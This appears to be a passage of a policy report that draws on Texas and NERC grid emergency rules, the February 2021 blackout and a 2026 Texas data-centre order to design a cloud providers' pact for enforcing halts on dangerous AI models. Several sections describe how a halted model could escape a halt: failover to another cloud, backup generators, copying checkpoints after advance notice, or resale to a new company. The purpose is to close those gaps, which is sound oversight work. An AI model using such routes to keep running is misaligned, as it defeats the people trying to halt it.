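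Even when all these conditions hold, an operator does not have to give help that is physically impossible, for instance because no line could carry the power. It can also refuse if helping would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. This second exception protects repair crews and transformers, and it keeps the operator from having to break one rule to obey another.

A pact that copied the legal exception would let a receiving provider refuse a workload that a court order or sanctions list forbade it to run. But most halts and suspensions don't legally bind a second provider, so the exception wouldn't apply to them and the receiving provider would have to help. It might argue that running a dangerous model violates a safety requirement, but it would need to cite an actual requirement, and few cover AI models on a cloud provider's machines. The exception also only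 removes the duty to help, so a receiving provider that wanted the business could still accept the workload unless some other rule forbade it.

R7 also differs from automatic failover in that the request comes from a transmission operator, a company that its neighbours know and that must be able to account for its actions to an auditor.

Operators have to keep evidence that they gave the help they owed. Dated logs, voice recordings, transcripts and electronic messages all count, and an operator that received no requests can sign a statement saying so. Under the same standard, a power plant or local utility that doesn't carry out an instruction from its transmission operator must tell the operator that it can't comply. If it relied on a safety or legal requirement, it must also keep a copy of that requirement as evidence. R7 doesn't explicitly require either step when an operator refuses to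 help a neighbour. Both would be useful in a compute-sharing pact. A provider that refused to take on a halted workload would have to tell the requesting provider and keep the halt notice it had relied on.

### When coordinators disagree about an emergency

Some emergencies affect areas under different reliability coordinators. NERC's *Coordination Among Reliability Coordinators* (IRO-014-3) gives them a duty to help one another much like the one in TOP-001-6. It also specifies what they must do if they disagree about whether an emergency exists.

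Suppose one coordinator expects lines near its border to overload, while its neighbour's computers show no problem. The first coordinator must notify every coordinator the emergency would affect. The neighbour must then operate as though the emergency exists, perhaps by postponing maintenance on nearby lines. The first coordinator draws up an action plan, and the neighbour must carry it out even if it still disagrees.

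| Requirement | Duty | Exceptions | How long coordinators keep evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3 | Notify other affected coordinators | None | 90 days for logs and voice recordings |
| R4 | Act as though a disputed emergency exists | None | 90 days for logs and voice recordings |
| R5 | Draw up a plan, if you identified the disputed emergency | None | 12 months |
| R6 | Follow that plan, if the emergency affects you | Violating safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements | Three calendar years plus the current one |
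| R7 | Assist if asked and able, once the requester has used its own emergency procedures | Physical impossibility, or the same violations as in R6 | 90 days for logs and voice recordings |

For R3, R4 and R7, coordinators must keep any other evidence from the time of their last audit. R6, which can require a coordinator to follow a plan it disagrees with, has the longest retention period.

The rule favours the coordinator that sees danger, probably because a false alarm does much less harm than an ignored warning. If that coordinator is wrong, its neighbour has postponed some maintenance or run some expensive power plants unnecessarily. If it is right and the neighbour does nothing, both areas could lose power. Acting first also saves time, since the two can work out afterwards whose computer results were right.

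If a pact applied this rule to outages, a receiving provider would have to take a competitor's workloads even if it doubted the emergency. The pact could also apply the rule to halts, in which case the provider would have to keep a halted model off even if it doubted that the model was dangerous. A pact that did both could create opposite duties for the same workload. For example, if a provider halted a customer's model just before a fire destroyed the data centre, the receiving provider would have to restore the data centre's workloads but keep that model off.

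Requirement R18 of TOP-001-6 suggests how to resolve such a conflict. It covers system operating limits, which are values, such as a number of megawatts, that part of the grid must stay within to operate safely. When operators have different limits for the same equipment, R18 requires them to follow the most restrictive one. If one operator calculates that a shared line can carry 900 megawatts and its neighbour calculates 1,000, both must keep to 900. R18 has no exceptions, and operators can use logs, recordings and messages to show that they complied.

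Under a similar rule for workloads, a receiving provider would have to respect another provider's halt even if it would have let the model run. But the grid rule works partly because the standard also requires operators to use their coordinator's method to check whether they have exceeded a line's limit, even if they disagree about what the limit should be. Cloud providers have no common method for judging whether a model is dangerous, so the most cautious member would decide for all of them.

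Grid coordinators plan much of their cooperation before an emergency. The IRO-014-3 standard requires them to have procedures for notifying one another, sharing information and handling shortages. They must review these procedures at least every 15 months, and every coordinator that would have to act under an updated procedure must agree to it in writing. A coordinator therefore usually knows what a neighbour might ask of it.

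NERC grades a failure to notify by how many affected coordinators were not told. Missing one is normally the mildest violation, and missing four or more is the most severe. But if the emergency affected only one other coordinator, failing to tell it is also severe, so that a coordinator with few neighbours can't treat the duty lightly. This way of grading would suit halt notices less well, because one uninformed provider could be enough to restart a model, just as one small host was enough to bring Parler back online.

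Both standards appear to be current. TOP-001-6 became enforceable on 1 April 2024, according to Certrec, and FERC approved IRO-014-3 in November 2015. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), a late August briefing from the body that oversees compliance in Texas, lists the standards due to take effect over the next few years and includes no replacement for either.

### Moving customers between grids in Texas

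ERCOT's generators don't run in step with those of neighbouring grids, so power can't flow freely across the boundary. Some passes through direct-current links. Engineers can also use a block load transfer, which switches a group of customers near the boundary from one grid's lines to the other's, so that different power plants supply them. This is the closest grid equivalent to failover between clouds.

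ERCOT has used these transfers to help its neighbours as well as itself. On 28 September 2005, four days after Hurricane Rita struck near the Texas-Louisiana border, ERCOT's *Operations Bulletin 217* (2005) introduced a temporary procedure for supplying other grids with emergency power. Control-room staff had to consult engineers about the security of the Texas grid and notify the chief system operator. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 480* (2010) required staff to restore customers by transfer as quickly as possible, but only under specific instructions and if the Texas grid would stay reliable.

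The current rules are in section 6.5.9.5 of ERCOT's protocols. This report uses the July 2026 edition. ERCOT's *Protocol Library* lists five later revisions to section 6 by 1 December, though they may not have changed the rules on transfers.

ERCOT must approve any transfer in its computer model of the grid, unless a government order requires it. To move customers out of Texas's grid, ERCOT also needs the neighbouring grid operator's permission and must confirm beforehand that the transfer is available. The company that owns the lines on the Texas side must register the transfer point in advance, with meters, agreements and billing arrangements in place. That company must also work with ERCOT to make sure there is enough generation before anyone serves the additional customers.

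Whichever grid would receive the customers can refuse them. The neighbour can withhold its permission, and ERCOT may accept incoming customers only if they won't endanger its own grid's reliability. A government order can replace ERCOT's approval, but the section contains no similar exception for the neighbour's permission.

The section doesn't require customers to return to their usual grid by a certain date or as soon as it is working again. The receiving grid may reduce or end a transfer during an emergency of its own, whether or not the other grid has recovered. A compute-sharing pact without a time limit would leave more room for abuse, since a customer that had entered a second cloud without the usual checks could stay there.

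ERCOT may leave small transfers, those of 10 megawatts or less, out of its computer model. Ten megawatts is enough for a few thousand homes. In an emergency, the line company can make such a transfer first and tell ERCOT as soon as practicable. If the transfer lasts a long time, ERCOT can require the company to add it to the model. These lighter rules are sensible on a grid because a small block of customers can do little harm. Size is a much poorer guide to the danger of an AI workload, since a single copy of a dangerous model may need few chips. A pact that let small workloads move before they were checked would exempt some of the workloads it is most important to halt.

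The rules also take some account of what customers have agreed to. ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2019) describes a proposal by Golden Spread Electric Cooperative to stop using certain local transfers at an emergency stage reserved for customers whose contracts allow interruptions. The customers in those transfers had ordinary service and hadn't agreed to interruptions. An ERCOT committee unanimously recommended the change. Some cloud customers, such as a bank that isn't allowed to store its data abroad, would have similar objections to being moved unexpectedly.

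### How far the comparison holds

In block load transfers, grid operators prepare emergency help in detail, but the receiving operator can still refuse. Automatic failover is also prepared in advance, but the receiving provider often doesn't decide whether to accept the workload. A pact could require that decision, at least for large AI workloads, and the grid's example suggests that operators can work under such a requirement.

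A disconnected customer also stays disconnected during a block load transfer. A utility that cuts off a house for an unpaid bill usually does so at the house's own meter, so changing which grid feeds the street doesn't restore the house's power. But when a cloud provider halts a workload, it acts on its own machines, and the copy of the weights at another provider is unaffected. Model locking, the proposal to encrypt weights so that only authorised chips can run them, would work more like the switch at the meter. Until it exists, the receiving provider has to learn of the halt in some other way.

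Grid operators also rarely need to know what a customer does with electricity before they help supply it. They consider how much power the customer draws and whether the lines can carry it. A compute provider asked to take another provider's workload, by contrast, could have plenty of free chips and still have a good reason to refuse. The grid's capacity rules would be fairly easy to adapt to a compute-sharing pact, but they don't cover how to decide whether a particular customer is too dangerous to serve.

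The case for compulsory help is also weaker for cloud providers than for grid operators. A grid operator that refuses to help may lose power itself when the failure spreads. A cloud provider that turns away a competitor's customers usually keeps running, although a rush of new customers could strain it. Refusal mainly harms the customers who are already offline, and the harm could be serious for a hospital. But the receiving provider would seldom endanger its own service by taking a few minutes to check for a halt.

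Grid operators also share information more freely in an emergency. During a severe shortage, ERCOT lifts its confidentiality rules on transmission operations and system capacity to the extent needed to restore reliability. A requesting provider that has promised its customers confidentiality might hesitate to explain why it stopped a workload, unless its contracts make an exception for halts.

The biggest difference between grid operators and compute providers is that grid operators answer to a common authority. NERC applies the same standards to companies that might otherwise refuse to cooperate, and it needs FERC's approval for new standards. A Federal Register (2026) notice from February, for example, covers its requests for approval of several standards on data and modelling. In an emergency, a reliability coordinator can also give instructions to the operators in its area. No organisation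 has similar authority over Amazon, Microsoft and Google, let alone small hosts and resellers. In a pact, providers could agree to follow a coordinator's decisions and let auditors inspect their records, but a provider that disliked those terms could stay out.

Data centres will soon face more grid regulation. On 16 July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to write standards on the risks that large computing loads pose to the grid, and to set criteria for registering the companies responsible for those loads. According to Coyne, both are due by 31 December 2026. The order deals with data centres as users of electricity, so a company could comply with every resulting standard while running a model that another provider had halted.

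## How Texas decides whose power is cut and when it returns

Mutual assistance can't solve a shortage when the neighbours have no power to spare, or no lines to send it over. ERCOT can get little help from other grids, since its direct-current links to them could bring in only slightly more than 1,000 megawatts in 2021. A grid operator without enough power has to cut off some customers to keep the whole grid from failing, a step called load shedding. A receiving provider that ran short of chips would similarly have to choose between workloads. Texas has detailed rules for choosing whose power to cut, and a disaster in February 2021 exposed their weaknesses.

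### The three alert levels

ERCOT watches its reserves (the extra power it could call on quickly) and the frequency of the grid's alternating current, which is normally 60 hertz, or cycles per second. When customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, generators disconnect automatically to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse.

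ERCOT's *August 1 2026 Nodal Operating Guide* (2026) sets three levels of emergency alert:

| Level | Reserves | Frequency | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 2,500 megawatts | No trigger | Start more generators, import power, call on customers paid to reduce their use |
| 2 | Below 2,000 megawatts | Below 59.91 hertz for 15 minutes | Lower the voltage, interrupt large customers who sell this service, appeal to the public |
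| 3 | ERCOT can't keep them above 1,500 megawatts | Below 59.91 hertz for 20 minutes, or below 59.8 hertz for any time | Order utilities to cut off other customers |

The reserve triggers for Levels 1 and 2 apply only if ERCOT doesn't expect reserves to recover within 30 minutes. Under the frequency triggers in the table, ERCOT may act but doesn't have to. However, it must declare Level 3 if the frequency stays below 59.91 hertz for 25 minutes, and must act immediately if it drops below 59.5 hertz. ERCOT can skip levels if there is no time to go through them in order.

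Customers who have agreed to interruptions generally lose power before those who haven't. At Level 2, ERCOT can choose randomly among the large customers who sell it the right to interrupt them. ERCOT (2026) also instructs its control-room staff to tell certain large customers that share a site with generators to reduce their use or switch to backup power before Level 3. These earlier steps can be enough to avoid cutting off ordinary customers. In September 2023, ERCOT reached Level 2 in its first emergency operations since the 2021 storm, as RTO Insider's *ERCOT Voltage Drop Leads to EEA Level 2* reports, but did not have to cut them off.

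### How utilities divide and make the cuts

At Level 3, ERCOT orders cuts in blocks of 100 megawatts. It aims to keep the frequency at 59.91 hertz or higher and restore 1,500 megawatts of reserves within 30 minutes. It tells each transmission operator how much to cut, but the operators and local utilities choose which customers lose power.

Each operator's share of a cut is its customers' percentage of total demand at the latest summer or winter peak. If its customers accounted for 10 percent of that peak, it must make 300 megawatts of a 3,000-megawatt cut. ERCOT publishes the shares in advance, so nobody has to negotiate them while the frequency is falling. It posted the summer 2026 table on 20 March, to take effect on 1 April (*Posting of Summer Load Shed Tables*, 2026).

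Suppose the operator can cut 220 of its 300 megawatts with remotely controlled switches. It must do so without delay, and within 30 minutes at most. It has up to an hour to cut the other 80 megawatts in other ways, such as sending crews to switch off lines by hand. It must also report its progress to ERCOT within 30 minutes of the order, or whenever ERCOT asks.

Once the crews have finished, the operator may have them switch off more lines so that it can reconnect some of the customers it cut remotely. The total cut stays the same, but the operator can use the remote switches again if ERCOT orders another cut.

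Utilities usually disconnect whole circuits, each of which may supply hundreds or thousands of homes. They rotate the outages to share the hardship, switching off one group of circuits for perhaps 15 or 30 minutes, then reconnecting it and switching off another. This keeps the total reduction at the level ERCOT ordered while each household loses power only briefly.

Utilities can rotate which circuits are cut, but the guide forbids them to reduce the total cut or reverse any other required action without ERCOT's authorization, even if the situation appears to have improved. ERCOT ends the alert once it has enough power to cover the shortage and restore adequate reserves. Where practical, it steps down through the alert levels in reverse order. Utilities restore service when ERCOT specifically authorizes them to.

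### The priority order

Section 4.5.2 of the guide ranks the goals that ERCOT's emergency procedures must meet. If ERCOT can't meet them all, it must follow this order:

1. Keep power flowing to the equipment that nuclear plants need for their own operation.
2. Secure the power that other plants need to start.
3. Operate plants that are isolated from ERCOT and have no communication with it.
4. Restore service to critical customers, namely military sites, facilities needed to restore the grid, law enforcement, facilities affecting public health, and communications.
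5. Make the fullest use of the grid's capacity.
6. Use reserve services as far as conditions permit.
7. Use the electricity market as far as reliability permits.
8. Restore all customers after a major disturbance, starting with larger groups.

A ninth item says that ERCOT must manage the operating limits that guard against spreading failures in the same way as usual.

Nuclear plants get power back first because their fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, and the cooling equipment needs power. Other power plants come before hospitals because hospitals can't get power from the grid until the plants run. A receiving provider would have a similar reason to restore its own login and network systems before any customer's workload.

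The list does not specify which circuits to cut, so each utility decides using its own list of critical customers. In 2021, the utilities' lists left out many facilities that power plants relied on for fuel.

### February 2021

Early on 15 February 2021, extreme cold was shutting down power plants across Texas, just after electricity demand had reached a winter record. According to NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas*, the report of a joint inquiry with FERC, ERCOT declared a Level 1 emergency at 12:15 a.m. and ordered the first 1,000 megawatts of cuts at 1:20 a.m. More plants failed, and the frequency fell so low that ERCOT had nine minutes to raise it before about 17,000 megawatts of generators disconnected automatically, which could have blacked out the entire Texas grid. The frequency stayed that low for more than four minutes before it recovered.

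By 7 p.m. ERCOT had ordered 20,000 megawatts of cuts, and load shedding continued for nearly three days. Together with smaller cuts in neighbouring grids, these cuts were the largest controlled load shedding in American history. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days, because of the cuts or weather damage to their lines. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

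The rotation of outages broke down because the cuts were too large. Oncor, one of the state's biggest utilities, had planned to rotate outages every 15 or 30 minutes, according to The Texas Tribune's *Paperwork failures worsened Texas blackouts* (2021). Oncor's share of the cuts was 8,000 megawatts, enough to power 1.6 million homes, and its chief executive, Allen Nye, said rotation "quickly became impossible".

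At the worst point, utilities had to cut about 28 percent of ERCOT's peak demand. They were supposed to keep at least 25 percent of demand on circuits with automatic switches, the last defence against a collapse in frequency. They were also supposed to spare circuits that served hospitals and police stations. If these rules left 60 percent of demand available for rotating cuts, each circuit in the rotation would have been off nearly half the time. The inquiry found that operators also had to use some of the circuits with automatic switches for ordinary cuts.

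### How the cuts reached the gas supply

Many Texas power plants burn natural gas, and many of the wells, processing plants and compressors that supply it run on electricity. Oncor's list of critical customers included only 35 gas facilities when the storm began. When ERCOT ordered power cuts, Oncor unknowingly cut off other gas facilities that were supplying fuel to power plants.

Gas companies got critical status only if they applied for it with a form, and no rule required them to apply. An executive of Energy Transfer, one of the country's largest pipeline companies, told state senators that the company learned of the form only during the storm. The Texas Tribune reports that other companies knew about critical status but assumed they didn't qualify. Some facilities became critical only when others froze, so even a complete list from the week before would have needed changes.

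Utilities then tried to correct their lists during the emergency. The head of the state's utility commission called Nye about dozens of gas facilities, and Oncor added 168 to its list by the end of the week. Before reconnecting a gas facility, a utility had to arrange an equal cut elsewhere. ERCOT's staff worried that each swap could upset the balance between supply and demand.

The inquiry's data suggests that these mistakes were not the main cause of the gas shortage. Across Texas and the neighbouring areas it studied, the inquiry attributed 58 percent of the decline in gas production to freezing and other effects of the weather, and 23.5 percent to loss of power. The second figure includes power lines damaged by the storm, and the inquiry could not determine how much of it was due to load shedding. Christi Craddick, who chaired the state's oil and gas regulator, told lawmakers that gas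 companies could have avoided frozen equipment if their production facilities had kept their power, but these figures don't support her claim.

The timing also suggests that load shedding worsened the fuel shortage but did not start it. Of the gas-fired generating units that had trouble getting fuel, 60 percent began having trouble before utilities cut power to any customers. Power failures accounted for 15 percent of the decline in gas processing on 14 February, before the cuts, and 21 percent on 17 February.

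ERCOT had not foreseen this effect because it orders the cuts but the utilities carry them out. The utilities knew which circuits they were switching off, but not which gas facilities supplied which power plants. Nye told lawmakers that he didn't know where the plants bought their gas or how it reached them.

A pact's members could easily have the same gap in their knowledge. A hospital's scan-reading software might be on the priority list while the login service it depends on is not, because the small company that owns the service never thought to apply. If the receiving provider shut down the login service to free up chips, the hospital would lose its software anyway.

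### What changed afterwards

In 2021 the Texas legislature passed Senate Bill 3, which required state regulators to set up a process for designating critical gas facilities. The oil and gas regulator now makes operators identify these facilities, so utilities no longer depend on companies to volunteer the information. Oncor's count of critical gas facilities rose from 35 to 795 and AEP Texas's from 11 to 171, according to *Texas grapples with gas, grid failure behind winter blackout*.

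As the list of protected circuits grows, fewer are left to rotate, so the remaining customers spend more time without power. In a long shortage, a utility may also have to choose among critical facilities, and to do that sensibly it needs to know which ones matter most. If a compute-sharing pact gave the highest priority to every customer who asked for it, its ranking would soon stop being useful.

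The inquiry recommended that reliability standards protect critical gas facilities from both ordinary and automatic load shedding. It also recommended barring them from programmes that pay customers to use less electricity in emergencies. A gas company might accept such a payment because it can stop for a few hours without serious loss, even though a power plant needs its gas at that moment. Cloud customers who buy cheap, interruptible computing could create the same problem for anyone who relies on their services.

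The current operating guide requires transmission operators to minimise the overlap between circuits they plan to cut and circuits that serve critical customers. They must also try to leave circuits that disconnect automatically out of their planned cuts, though they may include them if conditions warrant it. The guide doesn't require complete separation, which would be difficult when a compressor and a housing estate share a circuit.

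The guide's list for restarting the grid after a blackout gives priority to facilities needed to restore it, "including fuel sources", but the equivalent entry in section 4.5.2 doesn't mention fuel. ERCOT could still read the shorter entry to include gas facilities, but the 2021 storm showed the danger of leaving people to work out for themselves whether they count as critical.

Texas law also now requires load-shedding exercises. ERCOT's *2026 Summer Load Shed Training Exercise* (2026) announced a three-hour online session for 6 July, in which generating companies and utilities would talk through an emergency. Participants can discover that two companies have different lists, but they are less likely to discover a dependency that none of them knows about. Cloud providers could test for such dependencies more directly by briefly switching off low-priority workloads and checking whether anything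 important fails.

### Low priority and exclusion

When ERCOT sheds load to cover a grid-wide shortage of 300 megawatts, it makes little difference to the balance which 300 megawatts the utilities cut. The Texas rule on *Load Shedding, Curtailments, and Redispatch* requires emergency procedures to be "non-discriminatory". A halt on a dangerous AI workload, however, has to stop that particular workload, because stopping a different one of the same size achieves nothing. The halt also has to stay in force when chips are plentiful.

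A provider therefore can't enforce a halt by putting the workload last in its priority order, because the workload will still run whenever other customers leave enough chips free. Suppose a receiving provider has 10,000 chips and its other customers need 9,900. A halted model that needs 16 chips would still run on the 100 left over. Low priority is least effective against small workloads, such as a single copy of a finished model.

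Scheduling software can make this worse. Many supercomputer centres let small jobs jump ahead to fill gaps that are too small for the job at the front of the queue. A halted model that needed 16 chips could restart while an approved training run was still waiting for 5,000.

To exclude a workload, the provider has to remove it from the queue, so that it doesn't run even if every chip is idle. The provider's software would have to check for a halt before considering priority, and keep checking while the workload ran in case a halt notice arrived.

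A shortage and a halt also end for different reasons. ERCOT lets utilities reconnect customers when there is enough power again, but newly available chips are no reason to restart a halted model. A provider that had to free 1,000 chips during a shortage could count the 16 the halted model had been using towards the total. When the shortage ended, its software might then restart that model along with the other stopped workloads. Providers would need to record halts separately from cuts made to save capacity.

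ERCOT's guide contains a rule, not yet in force, that comes closer to a halt. Some large customers would volunteer to reduce their use early in a shortage. If one of them ignored an instruction to do so, ERCOT could have the utility disconnect that customer remotely. ERCOT could therefore single out a customer for its conduct. But when the early reduction ended, ERCOT would notify the utility so that it could reconnect the customer, even if the customer had given no reason to expect that it would comply next time.

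Customers also need different protection from a halt than from load shedding. Households in a rotating outage have done nothing wrong, so sharing the outages among them is a reasonable way to be fair. Rotating a halt would defeat its purpose, because the dangerous model would start running again while a harmless one was stopped. Halted customers need a way to appeal instead.

ERCOT's ban on unauthorised reversals would suit a halt better than its priority order would. Under a similar rule, a provider could not restart a model on its own judgement that the danger was over. The progress reports would also help confirm that each provider had acted. But the 30-minute limit for remote cuts would be much too long, because standby software could act much sooner.

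## When one data centre stops and its neighbour takes the power: a 2026 Texas order

In an emergency, a grid operator can order a data centre to stop drawing power so that other customers can have it. The order may achieve little if a neighbouring data centre takes the power instead. The Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state's electricity regulator, faced this problem in July 2026, when it ruled on two AI data centres that share a grid connection with a wind farm. It decided that both would have to stop. A halt on an AI workload can fail in a similar way if a second provider takes up the workload.

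### What Senate Bill 6 allows

The commission was applying Texas Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025. During the 2021 storm, millions of households had lost power while some industrial sites kept their lights on, as Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* recalls. The law, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, provides four ways to reduce large customers' use of the grid:

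| Measure | Customers it covers | When it applies | What the customer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load shedding | Those connected at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025, unless exempt | Utilities are cutting off ordinary customers | Let the utility cut its power |
| Backup order | New or expanded sites above 75 megawatts that can generate at least half the power they need | ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy | Run its own generators or use less power |
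| Paid reductions | Volunteers that use at least 75 megawatts | ERCOT expects an emergency and has given 24 hours' notice | Stay off until the emergency ends or it can safely return |
| Conditions on sharing a connection | New sites above 75 megawatts that join an existing power plant | Events that the commission specifies | Whatever the commission requires |

The 75-megawatt threshold applies to the total demand at a single site. The commission can lower it but not raise it. Inside Climate News reports that some analysts worried developers would build sites just below the threshold. The law's load-shedding clause contains no megawatt figure, though many accounts, including Utility Dive's report on the signing of the law, apply the threshold there too.

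The load-shedding clause exempts critical gas facilities and critical industrial customers. An industrial customer is critical if losing power could endanger life or safety on its premises (Tsveklova and Jamison, 2025, *Senate Bill 6 Reforms Interconnection and Co-Location Rules for Data Centers*). A data centre that runs a hospital's software probably wouldn't qualify, because the patients aren't on its premises. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, raised a similar concern about sites that serve health care, emergency services and banks. A compute-sharing pact could supply the standby machines these services would need outside the area of the power cuts.

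Tsveklova and Jamison call the load-shedding equipment an effective "kill switch", but they add that the grid operator can use it only in grid emergencies. The law gives Texas no authority to use the switch on a data centre for running a dangerous model.

### Two data centres behind one wind farm

Goodnight Wind is a 265.5-megawatt wind farm in the Texas Panhandle. Crusoe, a company that builds AI data centres, is developing a campus there with Google, and part of the campus will share the wind farm's connection to the grid. Under this arrangement, called net metering, a single meter records the difference between what the wind farm produces and what the data centres use.

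Sharing a connection can get a data centre running sooner, but the power it takes from the wind farm no longer reaches other customers. Senate Bill 6 therefore gives ERCOT 120 days to study each arrangement of this kind with an existing power plant. The commission then has 60 days to approve it, reject it or impose conditions.

Commissioners voted 5 to 0 on 23 April 2026 to approve the first data centre, Crusoe Load One (Webb, 2026, *Texas regulators let data center tap existing wind farm*). They required it to be able to cut 265.5 megawatts within 30 minutes in an emergency. Crusoe and the wind farm had already applied in Docket 59220 to add a second data centre, the 260-megawatt Crusoe Load Two.

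ERCOT recommended that Load Two also be required to stop completely within 30 minutes. According to *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, by the law firm White & Case, that brought the combined curtailment requirement to 525.5 megawatts, almost twice what the wind farm can produce. The commission agreed with ERCOT in an order that White & Case dates to 24 July 2026 and Utility Dive to 23 July.

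### The dispute over double counting

The developers objected that ERCOT was counting the same wind farm twice. They argued that the commission could impose conditions only to replace the generating capacity that the arrangement took from the grid. The wind farm could have supplied at most 265.5 megawatts, and Load One's duty already covered that amount.

The commission replied that the conditions were meant to make the wind farm's full capacity available to the grid in an emergency. If Load One stopped and Load Two kept running, Load Two would absorb the wind farm's output before any of it reached the grid.

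Suppose the wind farm is producing 200 megawatts, Load One needs 265 and Load Two needs 260:

| Data centres running | Their total demand | Wind power reaching the grid | Power taken from the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 525 megawatts | None | 325 megawatts |
| Load Two only | 260 megawatts | None | 60 megawatts |
| Neither | None | 200 megawatts | None |

Stopping Load One cuts demand on the grid by 265 megawatts, but the wind farm's 200 megawatts become available to anyone else only if both data centres stop.

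The developers' argument is stronger than the commission's answer suggests. If Load Two had its own connection elsewhere in Texas, it would take 260 megawatts from the grid while the wind farm supplied 200, leaving the same 60-megawatt shortfall as in the table. So once Load One has stopped, Load Two burdens the grid no more than any other new data centre of its size would. But the other data centre might not have to stop until ERCOT ordered load shedding.

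ERCOT's argument about evasion is harder to answer. If a site never had to cut more than its power plant's capacity, a developer could put a 500-megawatt data centre beside a 10-megawatt generator and have to cut only 10 megawatts. ERCOT was handling more than 233,000 megawatts of applications from large customers at the time, so this loophole could have become a serious problem.

The dispute may matter less if the site grows as planned. Interconnection.fyi's *Colocation in ERCOT Evolves, Virginia Fast Track, and More* reports that a second wind farm, of 260 megawatts, is due to join the same connection by May 2027. The wind farms' combined capacity would then equal the data centres' combined duty of 525.5 megawatts.

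### The conditions

Load Two must disconnect fully from the grid within 30 minutes of ERCOT's instruction, using a physical circuit breaker if necessary. At the developers' request, the commission added that ERCOT should give at least 60 minutes' notice "when practicable". The data centre isn't paid for stopping and can't join the programmes that pay other customers to reduce their use.

Under the commission's general rules for these arrangements, a data centre also can't keep running by offering the grid electricity from another source. Latitude Media gives the example of a virtual power plant, a group of small generators or batteries that an operator controls together. The power released in an emergency has to come from the wind farm itself.

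The order attaches the duties to the sites and binds future owners as well as current ones. During the case, in March 2026, Crusoe transferred Load Two to Ensign Infrastructure, apparently a company set up to keep the project's debts and legal risks separate. If the duties had applied only to the original applicant, Crusoe could have escaped them by selling the data centre.

The commission also removed these data centres from the calculation of two local electricity cooperatives' load-shedding duties. Otherwise, households might have lost power to make up for a data centre that was already off.

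Between three and five years after the order, the wind farm and Ensign must ask the commission whether to extend, change or end the conditions. They can't simply let the conditions lapse. The law also requires a review at least every five years.

Crusoe had argued that it needed at least an hour to shut down because a faster stop could cause hardware failures across groups of servers and destroy work in progress. The concern about lost work seems exaggerated for training runs that save checkpoints often. The commission answered that the grid's needs came first and that developers had accepted a "known risk" in return for faster access to power.

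Ensign complained that ERCOT was getting a free service and could make the data centre stop even when there was no wind. The second objection has some merit, because stopping on a still day releases no wind power, though it does reduce demand on other power plants. Two outside groups, a power companies' association and the gas producer BKV, warned that the conditions could discourage similar projects. According to Utility Dive, the final order didn't address their arguments.

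No appeal against the order appears to have become public by early December 2026. Later changes in Texas dealt mainly with how data centres connect to the grid. In late July the state's energy agencies asked for more authority over data centres (Weber, 2026, *Texas energy agencies want more authority over data centers*). On 3 August Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect, including who owns and controls it. ERCOT postponed the next stage of its studies, but the commission later let it continue processing projects during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

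In September the commission adopted milder connection rules than it had proposed in March. DiGangi (2026) reports in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that the commission dropped a non-refundable fee and extended developers' deadlines for starting up.

### Why cutting the power doesn't halt a workload

ERCOT needs the data centres to stop using the grid, but it doesn't need them to shut down their computers. Latitude Media notes that a data centre can comply by reducing its computing or by switching to backup power. Senate Bill 6 offers large sites with backup generators a similar choice. A model that was attacking other companies' systems could therefore keep running on backup power throughout a power cut without the operator breaking any grid rule.

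The order may even make the site harder to stop this way. Chris Talley, co-founder of the data company GridTracker, said a project of this design now "essentially requires full backup capacity", enough to run without the grid for a meaningful time. He called this an untested assumption. White & Case says the 30-minute rule could encourage developers to install long-lasting batteries or build power systems that don't use the grid. Elsewhere on the Goodnight campus, Crusoe is already building 933 megawatts of gas turbines with no grid connection.

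Running a small dangerous workload on backup power would be easy. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, Load Two's 260 megawatts could run about 130,000 chips. The 16 chips that might serve one copy of a trillion-weight model would use about 32 kilowatts, which a modest diesel generator can supply. Senate Bill 6 wouldn't require the operator to disclose such a generator, because the disclosure rule covers only backup that can meet at least half of a site's demand.

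Cutting the power would also stop thousands of harmless workloads. The dangerous model could still restart elsewhere through failover, or on the same machines once the power returned.

An operator can also move work to another region before the power goes off. Google said in 2023 that during grid emergencies it could delay non-urgent computing or, where feasible, send some of it to a data centre on a different grid. In a public trial in Phoenix in May 2025, software from the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25 percent for three hours by slowing or pausing jobs. The trial doesn't show how well moving jobs between sites would work.

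The hour's notice that protects Crusoe's hardware would also be long enough to copy a large model's checkpoint to another site over a fast connection, so someone trying to halt a model would have good reason not to warn its operator. Even with an hour's warning, the operator would be unlikely to find 130,000 free chips elsewhere in time. Cutting grid power could therefore still interrupt a very large training run, unless the site had its own power supply.

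Moving jobs could also undermine the Texas order's own aim of saving power. If Load Two sent its work to a half-empty data centre near Dallas, that data centre would draw more power from the same Texas grid, and the emergency stop would save less than the meter at Goodnight showed. None of the reported conditions covers computing done elsewhere, since the ban on off-site capacity applies only to electricity.

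### What a stop has to cover

The commission defined the emergency stop by the result it had to achieve, then looked for anything behind the same connection that could prevent that result. A compute-sharing pact would need to treat a halt the same way. Its members would have to check whether the halted work could continue through the customer's other accounts with the provider that stopped it, the customer's accounts in other clouds, or any provider that had promised to take the customer's work.

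They would also have to consider companies under the same ownership. Senate Bill 6 is weaker on this point because its rules on sharing a connection don't apply if the data centre's parent company owned most of the power plant, directly or indirectly, on 1 January 2025. The cut-off date stops a company from buying a plant now to escape the rules, and the exemption may be a fair way to treat older investments. But a similar exemption in a pact would let a customer resume a halted workload through a sister company.

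Crusoe's transfer of Load Two shows why a halt should name the model as well as the customer. Otherwise, a developer could sell a halted model to a new company that isn't named in any halt notice. The audit that Abbott ordered would help regulators identify the people behind a company like Ensign, and a receiving provider would need similar information about an unfamiliar new customer. But unlike the seller of a wind farm, the seller of a model can keep a copy, so a halt would have to bind the seller and the buyer at once.

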